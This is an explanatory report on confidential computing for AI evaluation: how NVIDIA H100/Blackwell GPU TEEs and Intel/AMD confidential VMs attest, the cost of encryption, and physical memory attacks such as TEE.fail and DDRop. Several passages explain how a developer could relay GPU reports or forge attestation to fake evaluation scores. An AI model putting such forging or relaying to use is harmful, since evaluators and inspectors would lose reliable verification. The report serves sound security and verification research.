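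Academic groups had designed GPU TEEs before NVIDIA did, but they could not change NVIDIA's closed hardware. In 2022 NVIDIA and Microsoft previewed a partial TEE on an older GPU, the A100. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) reports that it protected data on the GPU but not code. Such protection would be of little use for an evaluation, because the host could still change the program that computes the answers.

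The H100's protection works only with a confidential VM on the main processor. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists three suitable kinds of processor: Intel's with TDX, AMD's with SEV-SNP, and Arm's with CCA, a similar design. The VM must be confidential because it runs the driver, the software that controls the GPU, and the driver holds the keys that encrypt traffic between the VM and the GPU. If the host could read the VM's memory, it could take those keys. SGX is poorly suited to this arrangement because an enclave cannot call the operating system or its drivers.

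Breaking the confidential VM therefore undermines the GPU's protections too. An H100 in a server with an unpatched AMD processor is exposed to Fabricked, BREAKFAST and the other attacks on SEV-SNP, even if the GPU has no flaw.

### A batch of test questions, there and back

Suppose an evaluation program in a confidential VM has loaded a model onto an H100 and now sends it a batch of questions:

1. The questions are in the VM's private memory. The GPU cannot read them there.
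2. NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the questions with a session key that it shares with the GPU, and adds an authentication tag. It puts the result in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all read.
3. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext across the PCIe link.
4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the questions and writes them to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
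5. The GPU's compute cores run the model on the plaintext and leave the answers in the same region.
6. The copy engine encrypts the answers with a different session key and writes them to the bounce buffer.
7. The software in the VM copies the ciphertext into private memory, checks the tag and decrypts the answers.

The host can see how much data crosses the link and when, but not what it contains. If the host changes a message, the tag no longer matches. Replaying an old message fails too, because both ends keep a counter that goes into the encryption and increases with each message. Current Intel and AMD processors do not provide this kind of replay protection for main memory against a physical attacker.

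NVIDIA does not encrypt the H100's own memory, which consists of stacks of chips inside the same package as the GPU, so the model can run at full memory speed. Hardware firewalls keep the host and other GPUs out of the protected region of this memory. The compute cores cannot write outside that region, so a malicious GPU program cannot simply copy the weights into shared memory. Only the copy engines can move user data out, and they encrypt it first. NVIDIA also turns off the GPU's performance counters, which might otherwise reveal information about the computation.

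The H100's only defence against someone with a probe is its packaging, which makes an attack difficult and expensive but provides no cryptographic protection. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker would have to open the package, with a high chance of destroying the chip, and that such attacks are outside the threat model. The VM's memory is probably an easier target, because it usually sits in removable modules with wires that an attacker can reach.

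The H100's confidential mode does not encrypt the GPU's memory, though descriptions sometimes say it does. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as extending memory encryption to the GPU's memory. That is true of at least one later product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) describe encrypted traffic between that GPU and its memory, which is outside the GPU.

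### From reset to ready

The host chooses whether an H100 starts in confidential mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip on the GPU board. It must then reset the GPU for a change to take effect, and the reset erases the GPU's memory and keys. The setting can be "on", "off" or a developer mode, which uses the same software paths as "on" but with the protections switched off. The host can choose the wrong mode, but the GPU's attestation report records which one is active.

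Three small processors on the GPU then bring it into a trustworthy state. All of them run firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

| Processor | Role |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware that the GSP will run |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and carries out the key exchange with the VM |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Decrypts data and checks signed commands from the VM, and erases freed memory |

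The start-up runs as follows:

1. The GPU's firmware erases what the last user left, sets up the firewall, and only then opens the PCIe link.
2. The driver in the VM places two pieces of GSP firmware in unprotected memory. The FSP copies the first piece, checks NVIDIA's signature on it and starts it. That piece then copies, checks and starts the second.
3. The driver and the GSP carry out a key exchange under SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices. From the resulting master secret they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic, 32 of them for the copy engines.
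4. Software in the VM requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it, or has an outside service check it.
5. If the report passes, that software marks the GPU as ready, and the driver begins to accept work.

In the second step, the host can alter the firmware in unprotected memory, but the GPU copies each piece before it checks the signature. Copying first avoids the time-of-check flaw that lets a host swap model weights on an ordinary machine.

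NVIDIA has given different accounts of which processor turns on confidential mode and handles attestation. It named the FSP in a talk and SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU.

Researchers also tested the firewall by reading the GPU's 16 MB block of control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 reads (0.02%) returned a value other than zero or an error code. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so the host can manage the GPU, for example by resetting it. It has not published what most registers do, so outsiders cannot judge whether those 1,042 are harmless.

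### What the GPU's report covers

NVIDIA burns a unique device key into each H100 during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a secret stored in its fuses and hashes of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The GPU then certifies the attestation key with the device key.

To check a GPU, a verifier sends it a fresh challenge and gets back a signed report. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root key. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

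The verifier then reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions. The report can hold up to 64 hashes, which cover security fuses, firmware, code that the driver loads into the GPU's small processors, and settings such as the firewall and debugging interfaces. If any hash differs from NVIDIA's allowed values, the check fails.

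None of these hashes identifies the model. The GPU's report is the same whether the GPU is running the product or a more cautious model in its place, so the program in the confidential VM still has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU.

A match shows that the GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA released, but not that anyone outside NVIDIA has reviewed it. Evaluators can compile their own scoring program and compare its hash with the launch measurement, but they cannot do this for the GPU's closed firmware. The security firm CENSUS tested H100s with Intel TDX on Google's cloud and reports in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* that attestation and isolation worked as intended. It also found that some measured firmware on the VM side had no available source code, and that vendor-run services added more parties to trust.

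The software in the VM has to check the GPU's attestation report before sending it a model. In developer mode, the GPU is marked as ready from the start, which NVIDIA lists as a known issue. The report would show the mode, but software that skips the check could send a model to an unprotected GPU. The auditors of WhatsApp's AI service found an omission of this kind.

### Tying two reports to one machine

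A remote evaluator has to check two attestation reports, one for the VM and one for the GPU, and also needs to know that the VM is using that GPU.

The simplest method is to have the VM check the GPU and refuse to continue if the check fails. If the launch measurement covers the checking program, the evaluator needs only the VM's report. Other designs send the GPU's evidence to the distant party:

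- In Microsoft's design, which Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe, software in the VM adds the GPU's hashes to a virtual TPM. This is a software version of the security chip in ordinary PCs, and AMD's processor vouches for its root key.
- *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's report in the user-data field of the VM's TDX quote, so that one signature covers both.
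- Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, send both reports to a separate service, itself in a TEE, which releases decryption keys only if both pass.

NVIDIA also runs a service that verifies the two kinds of evidence together, so customers can withhold secrets, such as the key to a model, until both pass.

If nothing ties the VM's report to the GPU's, a dishonest developer can combine evidence from two servers. Suppose one server runs the approved confidential VM with an ordinary GPU, while another holds a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The developer forwards the evaluator's challenge to both. The VM and the H100 each return a fresh, valid report, and an evaluator who checks them separately accepts both. But the model runs on the ordinary GPU, where the developer can read the GPU's memory and replace the model's answers.

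This is a relay attack, which *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes as presenting valid evidence from one environment as if it came from another. A fresh challenge does not prevent it.

Putting both reports under one signature also doesn't prove that the VM uses the GPU that produced one of them. The VM can place any data in the user-data field, including a report from a GPU in another building, so the signature shows only that the VM supplied the GPU's report.

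The key exchange lets the driver in the VM fetch the report over an encrypted session with the GPU that will do the work, which ties the report to that GPU. If the host forwards the driver's messages to a distant H100, that H100 holds the session keys, and only it can decrypt the model and the questions. This protection depends on the driver and the checking program, so the VM's launch measurement, or the chain of checks that starts from it, must cover both.

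Some researchers also want to tie attestation to a physical machine. In *PRA-TLS*, two TEEs derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine, so a challenge relayed to another machine cannot be decrypted there. That method links TEEs on one processor, and a GPU from another manufacturer would have no such shared secret. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) instead links a confidential VM's report to a TPM in the server, to show that both pieces of evidence come from the same chassis in a trusted data centre. The location matters because physical attacks can defeat the VM's protections, and an attacker with stolen CPU attestation keys can pass GPU attestation too.

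### What outside researchers could test

In a study presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined how well the H100 protects data that crosses the PCIe link. Their server had eight H100s and two AMD EPYC processors with SEV-SNP, and they gave one GPU to a confidential VM. They tested two VMs with different versions of NVIDIA's driver.

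The researchers could not look inside the GPU's small processors, so they watched the traffic at the border. They added recording code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to an encryption library, and inspected the shared memory from the host's side. They identified six data paths:

| Data path | What it carries | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Instructions that manage the GPU, and replies | Contents encrypted, but details of the queue exposed | Host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
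| Memory transfers through the GSP | Reads and writes of GPU memory by the driver | Timing may reveal the size of a transfer | No problem found |
| Memory faults | Reports of memory errors in GPU programs | Host can see when a fault occurs, a low risk | No problem found |
| Unified memory | Data that the driver moves automatically between VM and GPU | Main traffic encrypted, but a set-up channel exposed | Signatures should stop altered commands from running |
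| Memory erasure | Commands to erase freed GPU memory | Commands readable | Commands signed, but host could falsify the "finished" signal |
| CUDA | Model weights, GPU programs, questions and answers | Unknown | Unknown |

To exploit these weaknesses, an attacker would need control of the host but not physical access. The researchers did not extract a model's weights or change its answers. For an evaluation, the most serious finding is probably the possible loss of integrity in the command path. A host that drops or repeats commands might disrupt a test, although the study does not show that it could move a score in a chosen direction.

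The erasure problem occurs because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its "finished" signals travel unprotected. A false signal could lead the driver to reuse memory that the GPU has not yet erased. The damage should be limited, since the old data would still be behind the GPU's firewall and a reset erases everything before the next customer gets the GPU.

The most important data path runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs. The researchers could say least about this path because CUDA's main libraries are closed. They saw CUDA obtain encryption keys and call the encryption library, and inferred from this how it probably protects the weights and other data. They labelled their account as speculation.

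A later performance study offers some supporting evidence. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved 8.25 GiB of data from a newer B200 GPU into a confidential VM and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption library. Large transfers therefore seem to be encrypted on that GPU, but the count provides little evidence about smaller items, such as the settings that accompany each GPU program.

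Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Their paper does not record a reply or identify a driver version that fixes the weaknesses, so verifiers cannot learn from it which minimum version to require. They did notice that newer drivers have separate keys for memory erasure, whereas older ones reused a key from another channel.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers and its tool for checking reports, but not the firmware of the GPU's processors, the core CUDA libraries or the documentation of most control registers. The H100 has fewer known weaknesses than SEV-SNP, but this is only modest evidence that it is more secure, because AMD's design is more open to inspection.

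### The cost of the encrypted link

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, because the compute cores work on plaintext. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300 GPU at 99.8% of its normal speed. But the same platforms lost 13% to 27% of their throughput when they served language models, mostly because of the link between the VM and the GPU.

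Encryption slows data transfer between the CPU and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with more than 50 GB per second without confidential mode. At those speeds, a model with 140 GB of weights takes 14 to 40 seconds to load, but this happens only once. Test questions and answers are small, so bandwidth matters little after that unless evaluators also copy out the model's internal activations.

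The larger cost comes from the number of separate instructions that the VM sends. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each round of tokens can require many instructions to the GPU. The study found that confidential mode raised the time to send one from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test with a nine-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 instructions per round:

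added time = 185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured time per round rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. For a larger model whose rounds take 45 milliseconds, the same delay would add only about 5%.

Published overheads usually fall as models grow. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) tested three models on H100 and H200 GPUs and found an average overhead below 9%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overhead, and Phi-3 14B had about two-thirds as much. For Llama 3.1 70B on an H100, the overhead was close to zero. Overhead also fell as questions and answers got longer.

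However, Schambach and colleagues measured much larger losses for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H200. Throughput fell by 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64 at once. Differences in software may explain much of the gap between the two studies. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two model sizes and found a fairly stable loss of throughput. In confidential mode, however, the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

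The best evidence that software affects the overhead of confidential computing comes from a June 2026 paper by Asad and Grunseid. They tested B200 GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. They used the same server throughout and changed only whether confidential mode and TDX were on. With unmodified software, an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost 34% to 39% of its throughput. The GPU had to wait for the encrypted copy each time it returned a token.

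Two changes removed most of this loss. One moved the copying to a separate worker so the GPU could continue. The other recorded a sequence of instructions and sent it as a unit. With both changes, a 72-billion-parameter model usually lost less than 1% on one GPU, although requests with long inputs and outputs lost up to 6.5%.

| Source | GPU | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* | H100 and H200 | Three models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | Under 9% on average |
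| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35% to 63% |
| Yin and Wang | RTX Pro 6000 and B300 | Serving language models | 13% to 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3 8B | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, improved software | Qwen2.5 72B | Usually under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, improved software | MiniMax M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |

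NVIDIA's own figures are similar to the best of these. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from July 2026, advertises 98% of normal performance. Its table for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, and only two of the 14 test settings reached 98%.

Evaluations with short answers slow down by more than these averages. On eight B200s, throughput fell by about 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens per answer and by about 1% when it wrote 2,048. At the 14% loss, a ten-hour test would take about an hour and 40 minutes longer. That delay would seldom deter an evaluator from using a TEE, but a company that serves millions of customers has more reason to care about lost throughput.

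Future systems may avoid the bounce buffer by letting a trusted GPU access the VM's private memory directly. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for this in February 2026, but that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used bounce buffers with NVIDIA's 590 driver.

### More than one GPU

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. At two bytes per parameter, that is enough for at most 40 billion parameters, with no room left to run the model. Larger models have to be compressed or spread over several GPUs, which then exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Whether confidential computing supports this depends on the product and the date:

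| Date | GPUs | GPUs per confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, early access | H100 | One | None |
| By August 2025, "Protected PCIe" | H100 and H200 | Eight | Not encrypted |
| August 2025 | B200 | One | None |
| By July 2026 | B200 and B300 | Up to eight | Encrypted |

NVIDIA originally planned to encrypt the traffic between H100s. In their 2023 talk, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described copy engines that encrypted data for another GPU and sent it through a bounce buffer in that GPU's unprotected memory. When NVIDIA later released Protected PCIe, it announced that it had removed this encryption to improve performance.

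Protected PCIe gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, and traffic to and from the VM is encrypted. No other customer shares the connections, which removes one source of attack. But someone who can intercept signals at the switches or on the wires between GPUs may be able to read or alter the model's intermediate results. That risk is small in a well-guarded cloud data centre but larger when the developer under test owns the server.

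The mode works only with all eight GPUs and cannot replace its encryption keys during a run. The keys' message counters can eventually run out, which crashes the program. NVIDIA advises users to restart the VM to get new keys.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic, but in August 2025 NVIDIA supported only one B200 per confidential VM. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

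Papers that describe multi-GPU support as missing are therefore out of date or refer to a particular configuration. For example, Gu and colleagues could use only one H100 at a time because their server did not support more. Their GPU firmware was also older than Protected PCIe requires. An appendix to their paper describes that mode.

Encrypting data sent between GPUs slows them down, and better software cannot fully prevent this. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed transfers between B200s by about 10% to 18%. A model that ran on four GPUs lost about 1.5% of its throughput, compared with about 3% on eight, because fewer GPUs had to exchange results. Training, which involves more communication, was 10% to 13% slower on eight GPUs in most tests, and 24% slower in one that used a compact number format.

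Blackwell also lets the host control how the GPUs are connected. *The Serialized Bridge* describes B300 servers where host software divides the switches and GPUs among confidential VMs before the VMs start. That software is outside the TEE, so the VMs must rely on encryption and attestation to protect them from a malicious configuration.

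## Physical attacks on encrypted memory

A technician with a probe can easily reach the main processor's memory, unlike an H100's, and only encryption protects the data on its wires. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix had recovered secrets from this encrypted traffic using equipment that cost less than $1,000, in an attack they named TEE.fail.

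### Equal values, equal ciphertexts

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so a repeated value at one address gives a repeated ciphertext. Suppose a confidential VM runs an evaluation and stores each verdict as it goes. The ciphertexts in this example are invented, and much shorter than real ones:

| Write | Address | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x5000 | pass | 7C1E |
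| 2 | 0x5000 | fail | A940 |
| 3 | 0x5000 | pass | 7C1E |
| 4 | 0x6000 | pass | 03D8 |

Someone watching the wires cannot decrypt these writes, but can see that writes 1 and 3 look identical. This reveals that the first and third verdicts match and the second differs. If the first question was so harmless that any model would pass it, the observer knows all three verdicts. Write 4 looks unrelated to the others because the encryption also depends on the address.

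Patterns in the ciphertext can reveal a secret key. Software that signs a message often reuses a small set of intermediate values, in an order that depends on the key. An observer who can recognise the ciphertexts of those values can recover the order, and from it the key.

A replay works because the processor keeps no record of which ciphertext it wrote last. If an attacker puts 7C1E from the table back at address 0x5000 after the second write, the processor decrypts it and reads a pass.

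SGX's counters had prevented both problems until Intel dropped them. Chuang and colleagues, who carried out the TEE.fail attack, call the change a step back.

### What TEE.fail broke

Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost about $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-funded laboratory could attempt one. The TEE.fail team bought its parts second-hand and used old measuring instruments not designed for the purpose. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which the server's owner already has.

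On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, the researchers extracted the key of Intel's certification enclave, which let them forge both SGX and TDX reports. The server had every available patch and Intel's best attestation status, UpToDate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain with TEEs, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and reports that one forged TDX quote verified as UpToDate despite containing nonsensical launch measurements. Intel's announcement on TEE.fail lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

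The AMD result was narrower. The team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor. Ciphertext Hiding did not prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext through the processor but doesn't stop an attacker from reading it off the wires to memory. The keys belonged to the software in the VM, and the researchers do not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. This difference matters little for an evaluation, because the stolen key could be the one that signs the scores, as with Skyfall.

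The researchers then used their forged Intel reports against real software. They ran an interface for a large language model and a tool for hosting programmers' notebooks without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation checks. The attack did not require a flaw in the GPU. The team presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, along with a forged TDX report for a confidential VM that did not exist. Combined attestation relies on an honest VM to tie itself to its GPU, so without one the checks could not detect the swap.

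The researchers also attacked BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain inside TDX. A dishonest operator could have extracted configuration secrets and traded ahead of other users without anyone noticing. According to the Ritual essay, the attack targeted a test instance, not the production system.

Secret Network is a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' contracts confidential, and all of its nodes share one master key. The team obtained that key by attacking Secret Network's own enclave, without touching Intel's attestation software, so better protection for Intel's enclaves would not have prevented the attack.

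### Why one stolen key affects every verifier

Suppose an AI developer owns a single Xeon server and extracts its certification key. The server held nothing that the developer wasn't entitled to see, so as far as that machine's data are concerned, no harm is done. The people at risk are those who accept reports from it. The developer can now write a report on an ordinary laptop, fill in the launch measurement of an approved evaluation program, and sign it. An evaluator on another continent checks it:

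1. The signature is valid.
2. Intel's certificates show that the signature traces back to a genuine processor with current firmware.
3. The report contains the challenge that the evaluator sent a moment ago.
4. The launch measurement matches the published value.

Every check passes even though the evaluation program never ran. The certificate was accurate when Intel issued it, but it doesn't show whether anyone has since extracted the key from the chip. A verifier who accepts any up-to-date Intel processor is assuming that nobody has extracted the key from any of them, including those that attackers bought for that purpose.

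Memory on other servers remains as safe as before, but their reports become less useful because a verifier who doesn't know which machine to expect can no longer tell a genuine report from a forged one.

The damage is greater when a valid report gives access to a shared secret. In WireTap, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, they used a forged SGX report to join Secret Network's test network and received the seed from which the network derives its secrets. One compromised machine was enough to expose everyone's data. A developer that releases its encrypted model weights to any server with a valid report would run the same risk, since an attacker would need only one forged report to obtain them.

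### Two years of attacks on the memory bus

TEE.fail was one of five attacks on server memory that became public between December 2024 and September 2026.

| Attack | Memory | Access the attacker needs | Property broken | Products | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | Control of the host, and usually one brief visit to the machine | Integrity, including AMD's attestation | Mainly SEV-SNP | Firmware fixes |
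| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Control of the host, and a visit to install an interposer | Confidentiality and integrity | SGX on third-generation Xeons, and SEV-SNP | Out of scope |
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Control of the host, and an interposer | Confidentiality, including attestation keys | SGX on third-generation Xeons | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Control of the host, and an interposer | Confidentiality, including Intel's attestation keys | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Out of scope, no fix planned |
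| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Control of the host, and a brief visit to install an interposer | Freshness, and through it integrity | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Both vendors informed in advance; Intel and AMD promise no protection against physical replay |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive standards for memory modules, and current servers use DDR5.

BadRAM made a memory module misreport its size, so that two addresses led to the same place. Vendors could fix this because a processor can check for it at start-up. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on both BadRAM and the later Battering RAM, describes the second attack as proof that the underlying hardware was still exposed. Battering RAM used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros and passed the new checks by behaving normally during start-up. Afterwards, as The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers, it "silently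 redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations".

Battering RAM worked only on DDR4. According to SecurityWeek, its makers expected that a more advanced device could attack DDR5, because nobody had fixed the underlying problem. Fortanix, a company that sells confidential computing software, had also warned Intel about a possible attack in which an interposer replays old data.

About a year later, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) proved them right by describing a small board that drops chosen writes to DDR5 memory. In the toy table, losing the second write would leave 7C1E in place, and the processor would keep reading a pass. Parts for one device cost $159, excluding labour, when the team ordered enough for ten. TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice. DDRop's board runs at full speed and takes minutes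 to install, after which the attacker works entirely through software. The team has published its designs, so later attackers will need less skill.

On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the lost writes to gain access to memory that no VM should be able to reach. In one test, they switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext, and then restored everything they had changed. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation status did not change.

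The other test bears more directly on AI evaluations. The researchers started their own VM and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's TDX module then issued a valid report that wrongly identified the VM's software as the trusted program. A developer that wants a better score would use this attack, since it controls the VM and does not need to spy on anyone else's. The team reports interfering with VMs protected by SEV-SNP, but does not report forging an attestation for them.

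The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it. The distinction matters to a verifier because Intel can in principle revoke a key stolen with TEE.fail, but DDRop leaves no stolen key to revoke, since a genuine machine signed the false report.

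### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD both say their products do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel (2025) points to limits it had published in 2021, and therefore did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail, and AMD similarly refers to its own white paper.

The vendors have been consistent, and anyone who read those documents closely had fair warning, but many customers probably didn't read them closely. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article on TEE.fail, describes exaggerated promises and misconceptions among the companies that make and use TEEs.

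The decision also affects attestation. TCB recovery depends on a fix, so if Intel treats an attack as out of scope, there is no new version number to require and the vulnerable machine keeps its UpToDate status. Intel has also told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the encryption with a microcode update, so servers already in use will remain exposed until their owners replace them.

An attack that a vendor excludes from scope because it requires physical access may later become possible without it. In August 2026 researchers broke security protections in Windows 11 without physical access, through the configuration chip on some consumer memory modules, which lacked write protection. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) notes that earlier attacks like this one "needed a screwdriver".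 The attack targeted ordinary PCs, not server TEEs, but BadRAM relied on the same kind of chip.

How much the exclusion matters depends on who owns the building.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a tenant in a large cloud. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon's and Microsoft's as comparable. Someone would have to get an interposer past this security, fit it to the right server among many thousands, and rely on several colleagues to keep quiet. An AI developer renting a machine has no realistic way to arrange this to improve a test score.

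The cloud company itself, or a government that can give it orders, could also have physical access to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during shipping and compelled access as ways to get an interposer into a server. According to the essay, quieter methods are more likely. It cites national security letters, which are US government demands for records that usually come with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters cover certain customer records and not the contents of a server's memory, which weakens the example, but governments also have stronger powers.

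When a developer tests a model in its own building, excluding physical attacks from the threat model leaves out the one adversary the evaluator is worried about, which is the developer. The developer bought the server, can open it at any time, and can practise on a second one first. The equipment costs $159 or $1,000, a small expense for an AI laboratory.

The attestation still has some value. Without a TEE, one employee could edit the scoring code in a minute and call it a mistake. Falsifying a score despite the TEE requires someone to install a device in a server and operate it, which nobody could pass off as an accident and which colleagues may discover and report. The TEE also protects the company's score from an intruder or rogue employee who has only software access. But an evaluator who doesn't trust the company to report its own score should not accept an attestation report from the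 company's own unguarded server as proof.

**A state under treaty inspection.** Suppose two countries agree to limit the AI systems they train, and each wants to check the other's reports. The inspected state controls the building, the staff and the roads used to deliver the servers. It can also afford to open chip packages, which might be too expensive for a hobbyist. If the state has a strong reason to cheat, a signed report from hardware that it alone possesses is almost worthless for showing whether it did.

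That state also has doubts, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. Anyone who obtained Intel's copies of its processors' secrets could forge a report that made an honest country appear to have broken the agreement.

### Proving where a machine is

Since the encryption will not change soon, most proposed remedies try to establish that a machine is in a safe place. Intel leaves this to relying parties, who "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting", but they cannot learn those properties from an ordinary attestation report. The Ritual essay gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware it loads into its TDX machines. This is good for transparency, but anyone can run the same firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google.

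The cloud companies differ in how far they close this gap:

- Google had no signed statement that tied a TDX or SEV-SNP VM to its own data centres when the essay appeared, though it was reportedly working on one.
- Microsoft adds a certificate chain that shows a VM is running in its Azure cloud. On TDX, however, the processor's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published that layer's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version matches it.
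- Amazon signs the attestation documents of its Nitro system itself, so they always show who operates the machine. In exchange the customer has to trust Amazon completely, since Nitro offers no protection against an insider with physical access.

Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define it as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. It would work like this:

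1. A cloud company reads the identity number of each of its Intel servers.
2. It signs a statement that lists the number and names the company as owner.
3. A customer receives a quote, which carries the identity of the machine that produced it.
4. The customer looks for a statement with the same identity, and checks that the signature belongs to a company it trusts.

A quote forged with a key stolen from a server in someone's garage would fail at the last step, because it carries the identity of that server, which no reputable cloud company has endorsed. The customer does not have to trust the attestation service or anything the machine reports about its owner.

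The system is not ready for use. Zmijewski and Beaney's document is a draft from July 2026. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, announced the first release of a tool for generating the endorsements, but that version only extracts the identity numbers. According to the Ritual essay, there is no known equivalent for AMD. The keys that AMD issues to cloud providers for signing reports do part of the same job.

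An endorsement also shows who owns a machine, but not whether anyone has tampered with it. If the owner is the AI developer under test, its signature adds no assurance. The endorsement has to come from a party that the evaluator trusts and that physically controls the server.

Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, is meant for owners who cannot or will not sign such statements. At its first level, people visit a site and confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. The project plans to link the VM's report to the server's TPM and later to add continuous monitoring. Only the visits were in operation when the essay described the project, and its public register of machines could not yet be queried. Checking processors one by one is poorly suited to a blockchain with thousands of nodes, but an evaluator who needs one or two servers could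 manage it more easily, provided somebody guards them after the visit.

Companies affected by the attacks have already gone back to trusting operators. WireTap recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes. Every network found to have published a response either already required more than a valid attestation report for admission or added such a requirement afterwards. Secret Network, for example, now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically, while others need approval. This change is better evidence about the state of the technology than any vendor's statement, because these companies had money at stake and had designed their systems so that nobody had to trust an operator.

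### Revoking stolen keys

Each Intel server has its own certificate, so Intel can revoke a single stolen key without affecting anyone else. This is an improvement on the group signatures that Foreshadow compromised in 2018. But somebody has to notice the theft first, and a forged report looks the same as a genuine one. A careful attacker would use the key only a few times, for the results that matter, and never publish it. If Intel did revoke the key, the attacker could buy another server and steal its key.

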